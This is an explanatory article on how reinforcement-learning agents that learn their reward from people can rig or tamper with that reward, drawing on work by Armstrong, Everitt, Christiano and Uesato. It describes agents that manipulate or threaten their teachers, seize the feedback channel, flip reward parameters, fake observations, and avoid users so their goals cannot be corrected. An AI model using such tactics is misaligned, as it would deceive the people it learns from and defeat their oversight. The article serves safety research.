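# What counts as the right reward for an agent that learns its reward from people

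## Why learning a reward while acting on it raises a question of definition

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns from experience which actions earn it a high score. The score at each step is the reward, and the rule that computes it is the reward function. Games come with such a rule, but most other tasks do not. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to compute the right score from the robot's sensor readings. Designers usually start with an approximate rule, find that the agent scores well through behaviour they did not want, refine the rule and try again. Alternatively, the agent can learn the reward function from people, who demonstrate the task, compare the agent's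 attempts or correct it.

An agent that acts while people are still teaching it can influence what they tell it, and therefore which reward function it learns. This makes it unclear what "doing well" means for the agent, because we could judge it by more than one reward function.

### Histories, policies and learning processes

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) models the problem as an agent interacting with an environment for $n$ rounds. In each round, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation. The actions and observations from the first $m$ rounds, in order, form a history, written $h_m$. A history of all $n$ rounds, $h_n$, is called complete.

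A policy $\pi$ is the agent's way of behaving: for every history it fixes the probability of each possible next action, $P(a \mid h_m, \pi)$. An environment $\mu$ does the same for the other side of the exchange, and fixes the probability of each next observation given the history and the latest action, $P(o \mid h_m a, \mu)$. The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts from a prior $\xi$, a probability distribution over the environments it considers possible, and revises this by Bayes' rule as the history grows:

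$$P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi) \propto P(\mu \mid \xi)\, P(h_m \mid \mu)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so the agent computes the product for each environment and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The term $P(h_m \mid \mu)$ is the probability that $\mu$ would return these observations in response to these actions. The agent's choices therefore affect what evidence it collects about the environment, but not which environment it was in from the start.

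A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every complete history. (Textbooks more often attach rewards to single steps and call their sum the return; Armstrong and colleagues work with the total because it makes their results easier to see.) A reward-learning process, written $\rho$, is a rule that assigns probabilities to the candidate reward functions once a complete history is in:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

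Armstrong and colleagues define $\rho$ solely by these probabilities. The definition is deliberately broad, covering both a careful statistical inference from a thousand demonstrations and a rule that lets the agent pick whichever reward function it likes. The difficulty arises because the probabilities are conditioned on a history that includes the agent's own actions. When the agent learns about its environment, Bayes' rule guarantees that it is finding out about something already settled. The definition of $\rho$ doesn't guarantee this for the reward function, and some learning processes let the agent rig the result.

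### Learning first, and learning while acting

The difficulty does not arise if the learning ends before the optimising begins. In inverse reinforcement learning, a programmer collects demonstrations, works out a reward function that would explain them, and only then trains an agent on it, so the evidence is complete before the agent pursues anything. However, this approach does not apply directly to behaviour that people cannot demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. Any mistake in the reward function also remains uncorrected, and the agent can exploit it.

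Christiano and colleagues built a system that learned a reward while acting on it, using three processes that ran side by side. A policy acted in a simulated robot or an Atari game, and a standard algorithm adjusted it to maximise the reward that a neural network predicted. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and marked the better clip in each pair. The network then adjusted its predictions to give the preferred clips more total reward, and the policy kept learning from the revised predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of their time was enough for most of the tasks. Collecting the feedback during training, instead of beforehand, improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weak spots in the learned reward function. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built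 a research programme on this design in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In their approach, one component learns what to achieve while another learns how to achieve it, and the user gives feedback throughout.

When an agent learns its reward function while maximising it, a person can catch its mistakes, but its behaviour can also influence that person. Armstrong and colleagues observe that human feedback then becomes an optimisation target, because it affects the agent's score. People have biases and can be fooled, and an agent may exploit this by accident or through planning.

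An agent that learns its reward while acting can influence the feedback it learns from, but whether it gains by doing so depends on what it is set to maximise. The algorithm in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al.) adjusts the policy to score well on the network's current prediction of the reward. The paper treats changes in that prediction as a technical matter, to be handled by choosing training methods that tolerate a changing reward. An agent with the same teacher and the same clips, but set to maximise whatever the network will predict at the end of training, would face a different problem, because it could gain by influencing the feedback that shapes the final prediction.

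Most systems in use still avoid the issue by ceasing to learn. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual practice "train-then-fix", in which engineers train a policy, freeze it and deploy it until its performance slips. They argue that a system should go on learning if it still receives a reward signal after deployment and its world is too complex to master in advance. Of the four kinds of change they cite in support, two make the reward function hard to define: the agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender's repeated suggestions change what its user prefers, and the goals people set for a system change over time. Some companies already keep their systems learning after deployment. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the software company Cursor turns its users' responses into rewards and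 releases an updated coding model as often as every five hours.

### Intended, implemented and observed reward

In ordinary speech "the reward" can mean what the designer wanted, the function the program computes, or the number it outputs. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these three meanings. They start from the field's standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the world is in some state $S_t$ at each time step and the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action $A_t$. They then drop the standard assumption that maximising the MDP's single reward function completes the task.

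The intended reward is the reward function that expresses what the designer or user wants done. They write its parameters as $\Theta_*$. The implemented reward function is the one the system holds at time $t$, with parameters $\Theta_t$; it is typically a piece of code on a nearby computer, and people may update it. The observed reward is the number the agent receives, which the implemented function of that moment computes from the state:

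$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

The intended function would have given $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$ for the same state. On a social media platform, for example, the intended function might reward useful posts, the implemented function might count "likes", and the observed reward would be today's count.

The model also includes a rule for how the implemented function changes, $P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$. The intended reward $\Theta_*$ appears in it because users correct the system according to what they want. The action $A_t$ appears because the agent may influence the change, by altering the code or by affecting the people who update it. Designers hope that the implemented function will come to match the intended one, and they rely on certain conditions for this, such as the agent leaving the code alone. On this account, tampering means influencing the implemented function by breaking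 such a condition. Nobody can therefore detect tampering from the mechanics of states and actions alone, without first specifying which part of the world counts as the reward function and which conditions the designer had in mind.

Armstrong and colleagues' notation has no counterpart to $\Theta_*$. A process $\rho$ assigns probabilities to reward functions, but these need not favour the reward function anybody intended.

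Everitt and colleagues analyze online learning, where the agent learns and acts in the same environment that computes its rewards. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they do not work this out.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find out what an agent could gain by affecting its own reward function. The diagrams are made of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it maximises, and circles are all other variables. A solid arrow means that one variable may causally affect another. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision is an information link, which means the agent sees that variable before it chooses.

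The main rule for reading a diagram is that influencing a variable can be a means to reward only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. Otherwise, the agent either cannot change the variable or gains nothing by changing it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Agent Incentives* for problems with one decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy. In their terms, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if its expected reward could change when it is allowed to choose how its decision affects $X$ separately from how the decision affects everything else. A diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path decision → $X$ → reward.

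Their example is a recommender that earns reward for clicks. Its choice of posts affects the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. The opinions therefore lie on a causal path from the recommender's decision to its reward, and it may gain by shifting them. The opinions the user held beforehand also affect the clicks, but no arrow leads from the decision to them. If the designers instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts for the user as they were before any influence, the path through the changed opinions disappears, and so does the incentive to change them. This holds only if the model does predict the original user's clicks and its predictions don't reflect the effect of earlier posts.

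A second rule covers variables that affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions. The agent's only possible reason to influence such a variable is to make it more informative about something else. For instance, an agent that will act on a thermometer reading gains by making the reading accurate.

Four limits apply.

- A path shows that an incentive is possible. The actual numbers may be such that the variable has no effect, so a diagram can only rule incentives out.
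- It gives no measure of how strong an incentive is.
- It is only as good as its arrows, which somebody has to know or assume.
- The absence of an incentive does not mean the absence of an effect. An optimal policy may change a person's opinions as a by-product, with no path from those opinions to any reward.

When an agent maximises observed reward and the implemented reward function can change, its first action can affect its next reward by two routes. In $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, the agent changes the world to a state that gets a higher reward. In $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, it changes the reward function. Users care about the first route but rarely about the second. The corresponding diagram in Armstrong and colleagues runs from the policy to the complete history, then to the learned reward function $R$, then to the final score.

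### A child choosing a career

The first of two examples comes from Armstrong and colleagues. A child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor, and can ask either parent. The episode lasts one round, in which the action is $M$ (ask the mother) or $F$ (ask the father) and the observation is the answer, $B$ ("banker") or $D$ ("doctor"). The possible histories are $MB$, $MD$, $FB$ and $FD$. Whichever parent answers, the learning process assigns probability 1 to the reward function $R_B$ after $B$ and to $R_D$ after $D$. Every history is worth 10 under $R_B$ and 1 under $R_D$. The values are higher under $R_B$ because it is easier to satisfy, not because banking is the better life.

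There are four environments, one for each pair of answers the parents might give: $\mu_{BB}$, $\mu_{BD}$, $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$, where the first letter is the mother's answer. Armstrong and colleagues vary the child's beliefs about these environments.

| Prior | What the child believes before asking |
|---|---|
| $\xi_1$ | The parents agree; "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely |
| $\xi_2$ | All four pairs of answers are equally likely |
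| $\xi_{BD}$ | The mother will certainly answer "banker" and the father "doctor" |
| $\xi_{DD}$ | Both will certainly answer "doctor" |

In a gridworld version, played on a board of four squares by three, the agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer settles whether the reward function is $R_B$ or $R_D$. The father stands one square west of the start and the mother two squares east. Directly north of the start is a pile of money, worth 10 under $R_B$, and directly south is a stethoscope, worth 1 under $R_D$. Every step gives a reward of −0.1 under both reward functions. The episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall. Going straight to either object takes one step, going via the father takes three, and going via the mother takes five. Unlike the child in the one-round version, this agent can also choose not to ask,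 and the learning process then leaves $R_B$ and $R_D$ at probability one half each.

### Rocks and diamonds

The second example, from Everitt and colleagues, is a gridworld in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds about by walking into them. Part of the board is a goal area. Two parameters, each either −1 or +1, make up the implemented reward function:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

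The designer wants diamonds, so the intended reward function gives +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The system initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds by mistake, so a single rock in the goal area yields an observed reward of 1 rather than the intended −1.

Three squares on the board can change the parameters. One holds the user, and when the agent steps on it, both parameters take their intended values. Each of the other two holds one parameter, and stepping on it flips that parameter's sign. The designer hopes the implemented function will come to match the intended one. This depends on the agent stepping on the user's square and staying off the parameter squares, but the rules of the board don't enforce either condition.

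In this gridworld, the user reliably reports what the designer wants. The formal set-up of the career example has no such fact for a parent to report, and the parent's answer itself makes a reward function the right one. If the parents would disagree, nothing in $\rho$ makes one of them the better authority.

Even with the fact in place, a run on the rocks-and-diamonds board has no single obvious score. If the parameters change halfway through, one could score the run by the values in force at the start, those in force at the end, or those in force at each moment. One could also use the function the designer had in mind throughout, or the one the user would have left in place had the agent behaved in some fixed, harmless way. These methods can give different totals for the same moves, and an agent that maximises one total may have reason to visit the user where an agent that maximises another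 has reason to stay away. If the user's preferences also change, "what the user wants" no longer names a single function either. Anyone who defines success for such an agent has to decide whose reward function should score its behaviour, and from what time.

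## Optimising whatever reward the learning ends with

The simplest answer is to wait until the learning is over and then score everything the agent did, from the first step to the last, by the reward function it has learned. If the evidence leaves several reward functions in play, the agent averages their scores. Armstrong and colleagues define the value of a policy $\pi$ in this way:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

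For each complete history, the inner sum adds up the score $R(h_n)$ from each candidate reward function, weighted by the probability that the learning process assigns to that function after that history. The outer sum averages these totals over all complete histories, weighting each by its probability under the policy.

The inner sum uses the history both as the behaviour to be assessed and as the evidence that determines the reward function for assessing it. An agent can therefore raise $V$ by doing better under a given reward function, or by steering the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy. The formula does not distinguish between these. The inner sum assigns one fixed number to each complete history, as an ordinary reward function does, and Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from those numbers alone whether the agent can manipulate the learning process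 behind them.

The idea is older than this notation. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent "a pool of possible utility functions" (quoted in LessWrong's *Value learning*), with probabilities that depend on the agent's interactions so far. A utility function, like a reward function, assigns a number to each outcome. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, used a formula of the same form, with possible worlds in place of histories. Armstrong and Leike then wrote a workshop paper, "Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning". Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, summarised it as a study of the incentives of an agent that learns about its reward function while maximising reward, and of some ways to reduce its incentive to manipulate the learning.

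Researchers now also use that name for a different problem. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026), the learner influences the expert it is learning from, as when a self-driving car meets a pedestrian. However, the car has its own navigation goal, and it learns a reward function to explain the pedestrian's behaviour.

### The case for waiting

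A page on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI alignment, describes a delivery robot that is 60% confident its user wants an item at home and 40% confident the user wants it at the office. The right destination is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is eating lunch and could correct the robot. If the robot maximises the reward function that best fits the evidence so far, it values only delivery to the home. It then has a reason to take a wasteful detour around the restaurant, because the user might redirect the item to the office.

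Scoring actions by what the robot will have learned by the end removes this reason. Going home without asking is worth 0.6. Asking first is worth 1, because the robot will then deliver the item to whichever place the user names. The robot therefore values asking about the user's wishes just as it would value asking about a road closure.

Another advantage of this rule is that the designer needs only a procedure for turning a history into probabilities over reward functions. Nobody has to say what the person truly wants, or assume that a settled answer exists. People can keep revising the reward until the last round, and the agent has no reason to resist a revision merely because it conflicts with its present goal. This fits the common view that later judgement is better informed. For example, someone who has watched a robot tidy their house for a week knows more about how they want it tidied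 than they did on the first morning.

How much weight a person's later judgement deserves depends on why it changed. In a comment under his post *Reward function learning: the learning process* (2018), Armstrong lists three things that happen when an AI asks a person about their preferences: the AI learns about those preferences, the person learns about them too, and the person forms new ones. He thinks the third is essential, because human preferences are contradictory and incomplete. But it also gives the AI a way to manipulate the person, and he sees no clean way to separate the three.

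### Questions with a foreseeable answer

A thought experiment in Armstrong's 2015 paper, based on a comedy sketch, shows where the rule works and where it fails. An agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes baked and one that counts deaths caused. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which function is correct. If it doesn't ask, the probabilities stay equal and it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks and cannot predict the answer, it will score either 1 or 3, an average of 2, so it asks.

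Now suppose the agent has worked out from earlier evidence that the answer will be "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent does not ask. Although it can predict the answer, the probabilities would change only if it heard the answer. If cakes were the easier option, the agent would want someone to confirm "cake" and would give up some utility to make that happen.

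The child choosing a career faces the same incentive. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother is then worth 10 and asking the father 1, so the child determines the career by choosing to ask the mother. This is rigging, in which the agent steers the learning towards the reward function it would rather have. Armstrong and colleagues also give a formal test for whether a learning process allows rigging.

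They then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, which applies under both reward functions.

| Whom the child asks | Score under $R_B$ (banker) | Score under $R_D$ (doctor) | Function learned | Value to the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | $R_B$ | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | $R_D$ | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 higher than asking the mother, whichever reward function we use. The child still asks the mother, because it compares the 9 in the first row with the 1 in the second, which come from different reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues say such a policy sacrifices reward with certainty, because another policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the agent could learn.

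The certainty matters, because an agent that learns honestly can also choose a policy that looks worse on average under every function. Armstrong explains this in an earlier post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. Suppose an agent checks which of two equally likely functions is correct and then maximises that one, gaining 1 on it and losing 2 on the other. Each function then averages −0.5 over the two cases, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing. The agent is still right to check and act, because the loss always falls on the incorrect function. This reasoning doesn't justify the child who incurs the penalty, since it already knows both answers and learns nothing by asking.

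A reader's comment under the same post describes a case where the agent changes the person. The agent is deciding whether to give someone heroin or ask first. If it gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving heroin and 7 to asking first. If it asks, the person refuses, and it learns a function that assigns −1 to giving heroin and 1 to asking. Asking scores higher under both functions, but the agent scores each action by the function it would learn from taking that action. It therefore compares 5 with 1 and gives the drug without asking.

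### A pointless question, and a question avoided

Armstrong and colleagues tested the rule on the career gridworld, where asking is optional. They trained agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much total reward each action will bring in each situation. In both experiments they treated the mother's answer as correct. For comparison, they trained a second agent to maximise the reward function that the mother would name, whether or not the agent visited her. They ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

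In the first experiment, the agent knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The comparison agent quickly learned to act on this knowledge and go straight to the money, for a total of 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent visited the mother first, for a total of 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned it only 4.9, because the two reward functions would have stayed at probability one half each. The learning process assigns probability 1 to the banker's function only if the history contains the mother's actual answer, so the standard agent visits her even though it already knows what she will say.

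In the second experiment, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". By the mother's standard, its best option was to go straight to the stethoscope, for a reward of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The standard agent instead went north to the money without asking either parent. Because it avoided them both, the banker's reward function kept a probability of one half, and the money was nominally worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would have earned only 0.7. By the doctor's reward function, which either parent would have confirmed, the standard agent earned −0.1.

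One reader of Armstrong's 2018 post objected that a question gives an agent no information if it already knows the answer, so an agent that seeks informative answers would not ask it. Armstrong replied, in the comments under *Reward function learning: the learning process*, that this is the whole problem if the program treats asking a person as an endorsement of what it is about to do, rather than as a way to learn something. The agent in the first experiment goes to its mother for endorsement, and the agent in the second avoids both parents because it would not get the endorsement it prefers.

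These experiments illustrate the mathematics, but they do not measure how present systems behave, including language models trained on user feedback. The board has twelve squares, the agent has three possible beliefs about its reward, and the programmers chose the rule that only a spoken answer counts. Anyone can work out the best policies by hand from the penalty for each step and the two prizes. The training runs also show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these policies without any instruction to manipulate anyone.

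### Acting first and justifying it afterwards

Because the final reward function scores the whole history, an agent can also act first and later bring about a reward function that scores those actions highly. Armstrong's post *Reward function learning: the value function* (2018) describes a household robot with two possible reward functions. One gives a reward of 1 for cooking two pizzas, which are one step north of the start. The other gives 0.5 for washing away a mud splatter one step south. Both subtract 0.05 for each turn before the robot switches off. A lever one step west makes washing the correct function, and a lever two steps east makes cooking correct. The two functions start out equally likely, and the last lever the robot touches determines which is correct.

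The robot's best policy is to cook the pizzas, walk to the cooking lever and switch off, for a total of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it switched off straight after cooking, it would earn 0.95 under the cooking function and −0.05 under the washing function. The policy with the lever earns 0.8 and −0.2, so it is worse under both. But without the lever the two functions keep equal weight, so the reward for switching off straight after cooking averages only 0.45. In *Reward function learning: the learning process*, Armstrong writes that the walk to the lever earns nothing and serves only to "justify" the reward from the first step.

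This delay also affects which training methods can find the policy. Q-learning credits reward as it arrives. When the robot cooks, the probabilities are still one half each, so Q-learning records 0.45 for that step instead of the 0.95 it will be worth once the robot uses the lever. Armstrong concludes that such an agent has to assess each action by the outcome of the whole episode. The career gridworld avoids this problem because its two functions differ only in the reward for the last step.

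Counting only the reward still to come would stop the robot from improving the score of something it had already done, but it would also make the robot work against its own plans. The robot would start with the same plan, worth 0.8. Once it had cooked the pizzas, their reward would lie in the past, so it would have no reason to visit the cooking lever. It would turn to washing instead and, depending on its route, finish with either 0.6 or 0.25 by the reward function it held at the end. Scoring the complete history at least gives the robot a plan that it will still want to carry out halfway through.

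### Adding up the reward as it arrives

A variant of the rule scores each step by the reward function in force at that step, and adds up the results. The household robot then has a reason to switch functions midway. One of its best policies is to touch the cooking lever, go back and cook for a reward of 1, touch the washing lever, and wash for a further 0.5. Nine charges of 0.05 bring the total to 1.05, which is more than it could earn under either function alone. Armstrong calls this agent volatile. It never works against its own plans, because the step-by-step total is again an ordinary reward function, but he doubts that anyone would recognise its behaviour as learning. (The choice between scoring by the last function and scoring by each function in turn returns, as the final-reward and real-time objectives, when a person's own preferences change.)

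Standard reinforcement learning uses this step-by-step total whenever the implemented reward function can change during the run. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the agent maximises the sum of its observed rewards:

$$\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the implemented reward function starts out rewarding only rocks. An optimal agent of this kind sets both parameters to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds. It also has a reason to avoid the user, who would set the rock parameter back to −1.

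The agent does collect the diamonds, so someone who checked only for diamonds would miss the error. They couldn't spot it from the observed reward either, because that is higher than an agent could earn by following the intended function. Everitt and colleagues note that the incentive to change the implemented function disappears if that function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

### How an agent could rig the answers

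An agent can rig what it learns from a real teacher, even though a teacher is not a lever. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (2018), Armstrong describes a bot that guards the secret parts of an internet forum. It earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, which it judges by whether they know a password. As long as the bot can only check passwords, or send users a fixed message asking for one, it learns a fact it cannot affect. If its designers let it send any message, it can tell every user the password and then admit them all. Armstrong stresses how small this change is, since the learning rule stays the same and only the bot's range of messages grows.

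Wireheading means gaining reward by interfering with the process that produces it, instead of by doing the task. Another LessWrong post, *Value learners and wireheading*, argues that Dewey's kind of agent cannot wirehead in the traditional sense, because its probability rule fixes in advance which actions and observations may change the utility function. The forum bot also has such a rule and never changes it, but it gets the result it prefers by producing the observations that count as evidence under the rule. A fixed rule therefore stops an agent from rewriting how it learns, but not from influencing the people it learns from.

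Armstrong's 2015 paper lists ways to do this for an agent that learns its values by asking questions. The agent could choose whom to ask, or wait until people are tired before asking. It could phrase questions ambiguously, or lead people towards an answer through a chosen series of examples. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten them, or take over the communication channel and supply the answers itself. With most of these methods, the person sincerely gives the answer that the agent then optimises, so a record of the conversation might show nothing wrong.

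One of the rule's main attractions is that the reward can be revised until the last moment, but this also allows an agent to rig it. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. In the second of his 2018 posts on reward function learning, Armstrong suggests that designers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other good qualities, rather than give up on human feedback. He also recommends research into how to measure and control rigging.

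## Judging by the present: the current reward function and immediate approval

An agent that scores its behaviour by a later reward function can gain by influencing that function. The most direct remedy is to have it score everything by the function it holds now. At time $k$, a current-reward agent plans to maximise

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

where $m$ is the last time step. The standard agent's sum has $\Theta_t$ in place of $\Theta_k$. A future function that pays lavishly for everything therefore adds nothing to the current-reward agent's sum. Nor can the agent profit by altering $\Theta_k$, because that function was in place before the agent chose its action.

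On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the initial function gives +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. Suppose the agent can bring in two rocks and a diamond. If it first flips the diamond parameter to +1, as a standard agent would, it observes a reward of 3 when all three are in the goal area. The initial function gives that same state 2 − 1 = 1, and gives 2 when the goal area holds only the rocks. A current-reward agent therefore has no reason to flip the parameter.

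Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing "Gödel machines", agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. He had them evaluate simulated futures with the reward function they had while planning. Daniel Dewey's 2011 work, which also contains the pool of possible utility functions, belongs to the same line of work. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues describe a practical version that they credit to Dewey and Everitt. The system learns a model of the world and a model of the reward from data, then improves its policy only inside those models, so nothing the policy does in simulation can alter the reward model.

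### Planning around a change of reward, or ignoring it

The function $\Theta_k$ can change as $k$ advances, so the agent may pursue different aims at different times. On the board, it might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour time-inconsistent. An agent that plans several steps ahead has to make an assumption about how it will act after the change, and its treatment of the user depends on that assumption.

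One kind of current-reward agent correctly predicts that its later actions will serve its later reward function. Those actions are useless or harmful by the standard of its current reward function, so it has a reason to prevent the reward function from changing. In the causal influence diagram, the path runs from the first action to the next reward function, then to the second action, and then to a state that the first reward function scores. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents in general will tend to protect their present goals so that their future actions continue to serve them. On the board, this agent avoids the user, stays off the parameter squares and gathers rocks.

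The other kind of agent ignores changes to its reward function. It chooses each action as if it would also choose all later actions by the current function and never see a later one. This assumption is false, because its later actions will follow whatever function is then in force. But under this assumption the next reward function cannot affect the current score, so the agent has no reason to influence that function. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same device in 2016 to design agents that do not resist interruption. Everitt and colleagues find that on the board this agent gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or touching the parameters.

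The good result depends partly on the layout. The agent starts beside a wall with the user on the square below it, so the shortest way to the rocks crosses the user's square, and the agent is corrected only incidentally. The same agent would go on collecting rocks if the user stood in a far corner, and it would flip a parameter just as incidentally if a parameter square lay on the shortest route.

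A designer may prefer the agent that protects its reward function, for instance where accidents are a greater danger than a mistaken first version. The training algorithm may also affect which kind of agent the designer gets. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a method that values an action by what the agent does next, produce agents that plan around a change to the function. Q-learning values an action by the best that could follow it, and may naturally produce agents that ignore such a change.

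### Three assumptions and how they fail

These results assume, first, that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can inspect the function. An agent whose trading partners read its code might rewrite its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate, and the rewrite would score well under the current function because it leads to better deals.

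The second assumption is that reward functions carry no information about how the world works. An agent that plans around changes to its reward function may provoke one if it can learn something useful from the user's reaction. The agent that ignores changes does not need this assumption, because it plans as if it will never observe a later function.

Finally, a reward function must score only the state of the world, never the reward function in force at the time. Designers can easily break this rule by accident. One who wants a loyal system might add a bonus for every step on which the agent still values diamonds. Both kinds of current-reward agent then regain a reason to control their future reward function, because doing so can earn them the bonus.

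Even with all three assumptions in place, an agent can leave its reward function unchanged and feed it false input. In another version of the board, Everitt and colleagues let the agent see only four squares and had the reward function count the diamonds it saw in the goal area. The agent could visit a square that added a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It earned the most reward by filling its whole view with fakes and walking to the goal. A current-reward agent has the same incentive, since the fakes change only the function's input.

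To fix this, Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward function be applied to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that taped up the pictures still has the information to work out where the real diamonds are. But the reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly, and further training may change how the agent encodes them. The choice between planning around a change and ignoring it therefore arises again, now for changes to the agent's model of the world.

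### Corrections the agent can foresee

An agent that is indifferent to correction can make a later correction useless. The agent can push objects but not pull them, so a diamond in a corner stays there for good. Suppose the agent knows that the user will arrive in ten steps and will almost certainly ask for diamonds. If a diamond blocks the way to a rock, an agent that ignores the coming change will push the diamond into the corner if that saves a step. When the correction comes, the agent accepts it but can no longer collect the diamond.

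An agent that is uncertain which reward function is right can plan for several, and Everitt and colleagues suggest this may make it more careful about side effects. They also describe a way to combine this planning with indifference to correction, which matters most when the agent's model of the person is wrong.

The sum at the start of this section also contains no $\Theta_*$. A current-reward agent does what the designer meant if its present reward function is right, or if somebody corrects the function in time. The agent that protects its function makes that correction difficult. If the function describes one person's tastes, the agent also has a reason to keep that person's assistant serving tastes the person may have outgrown.

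### Approval of the next action

A current-reward agent still makes long plans, and a flaw in its reward function can spoil all of them. In 2014 Paul Christiano described a stricter proposal that removes long plans from the optimisation. His "approval-directed agents" take whichever action their supervisor would rate most highly at that moment. Uesato and colleagues write the supervisor's rating of action $a$ in state $s$ as $\delta(s,a)$. The supervisor is supposed to consider an action's long-term consequences before rating it. The agent maximises only the rating of its next action, which researchers call myopic optimisation.

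Judging actions by immediate approval has two advantages. The agent gains nothing by arranging for higher ratings later, because later ratings do not count when it chooses. And the supervisor only has to say which of the available actions is better, so nobody has to write down a reward for every possible state of the world, and any foresight in the agent's behaviour comes from a person who can explain it.

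But an action can still affect its own rating if the rating arrives after the action. In Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, the running example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's feedback. It might get the user hooked on addictive games, which makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. To model this, both papers add a corruption function between the feedback the user would give and the feedback the agent receives. In the simplest case, each state $s'$ adds a fixed amount $c_{s'}$ to whatever rating passes through it. An agent trained on these ratings ends up choosing

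$$\arg\max_a \Big( \delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c_{S_{t+1}} \mid S_t = s, A_t = a] \Big)$$

so it prefers a tampering action whenever the expected extra rating exceeds the approval it forgoes.

In Uesato and colleagues' solution, decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It carries out the first, $a$, and asks the supervisor to rate the second, $k$. Only the rating of $k$ changes the policy. Suppose one available action is to press a button that adds 50 to every rating. In ordinary training, the 50 points go to the button press. With decoupling, they go to whichever action the agent asked about at that step, and over many steps their effects on the policy cancel out.

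The proof for their policy-gradient version takes one line. The method changes the policy's parameters in the direction $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$, which makes $k$ more likely, by an amount proportional to the rating received. The average change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

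The corruption depends on $a$ and the direction depends on $k$. Because the agent draws them independently, the last term splits into a product. Its second factor is zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1. The remaining change is the one that honest ratings would have produced.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world with no protected channel for rewards. The agent's feedback exists only as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push or throw them. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies every later reading.

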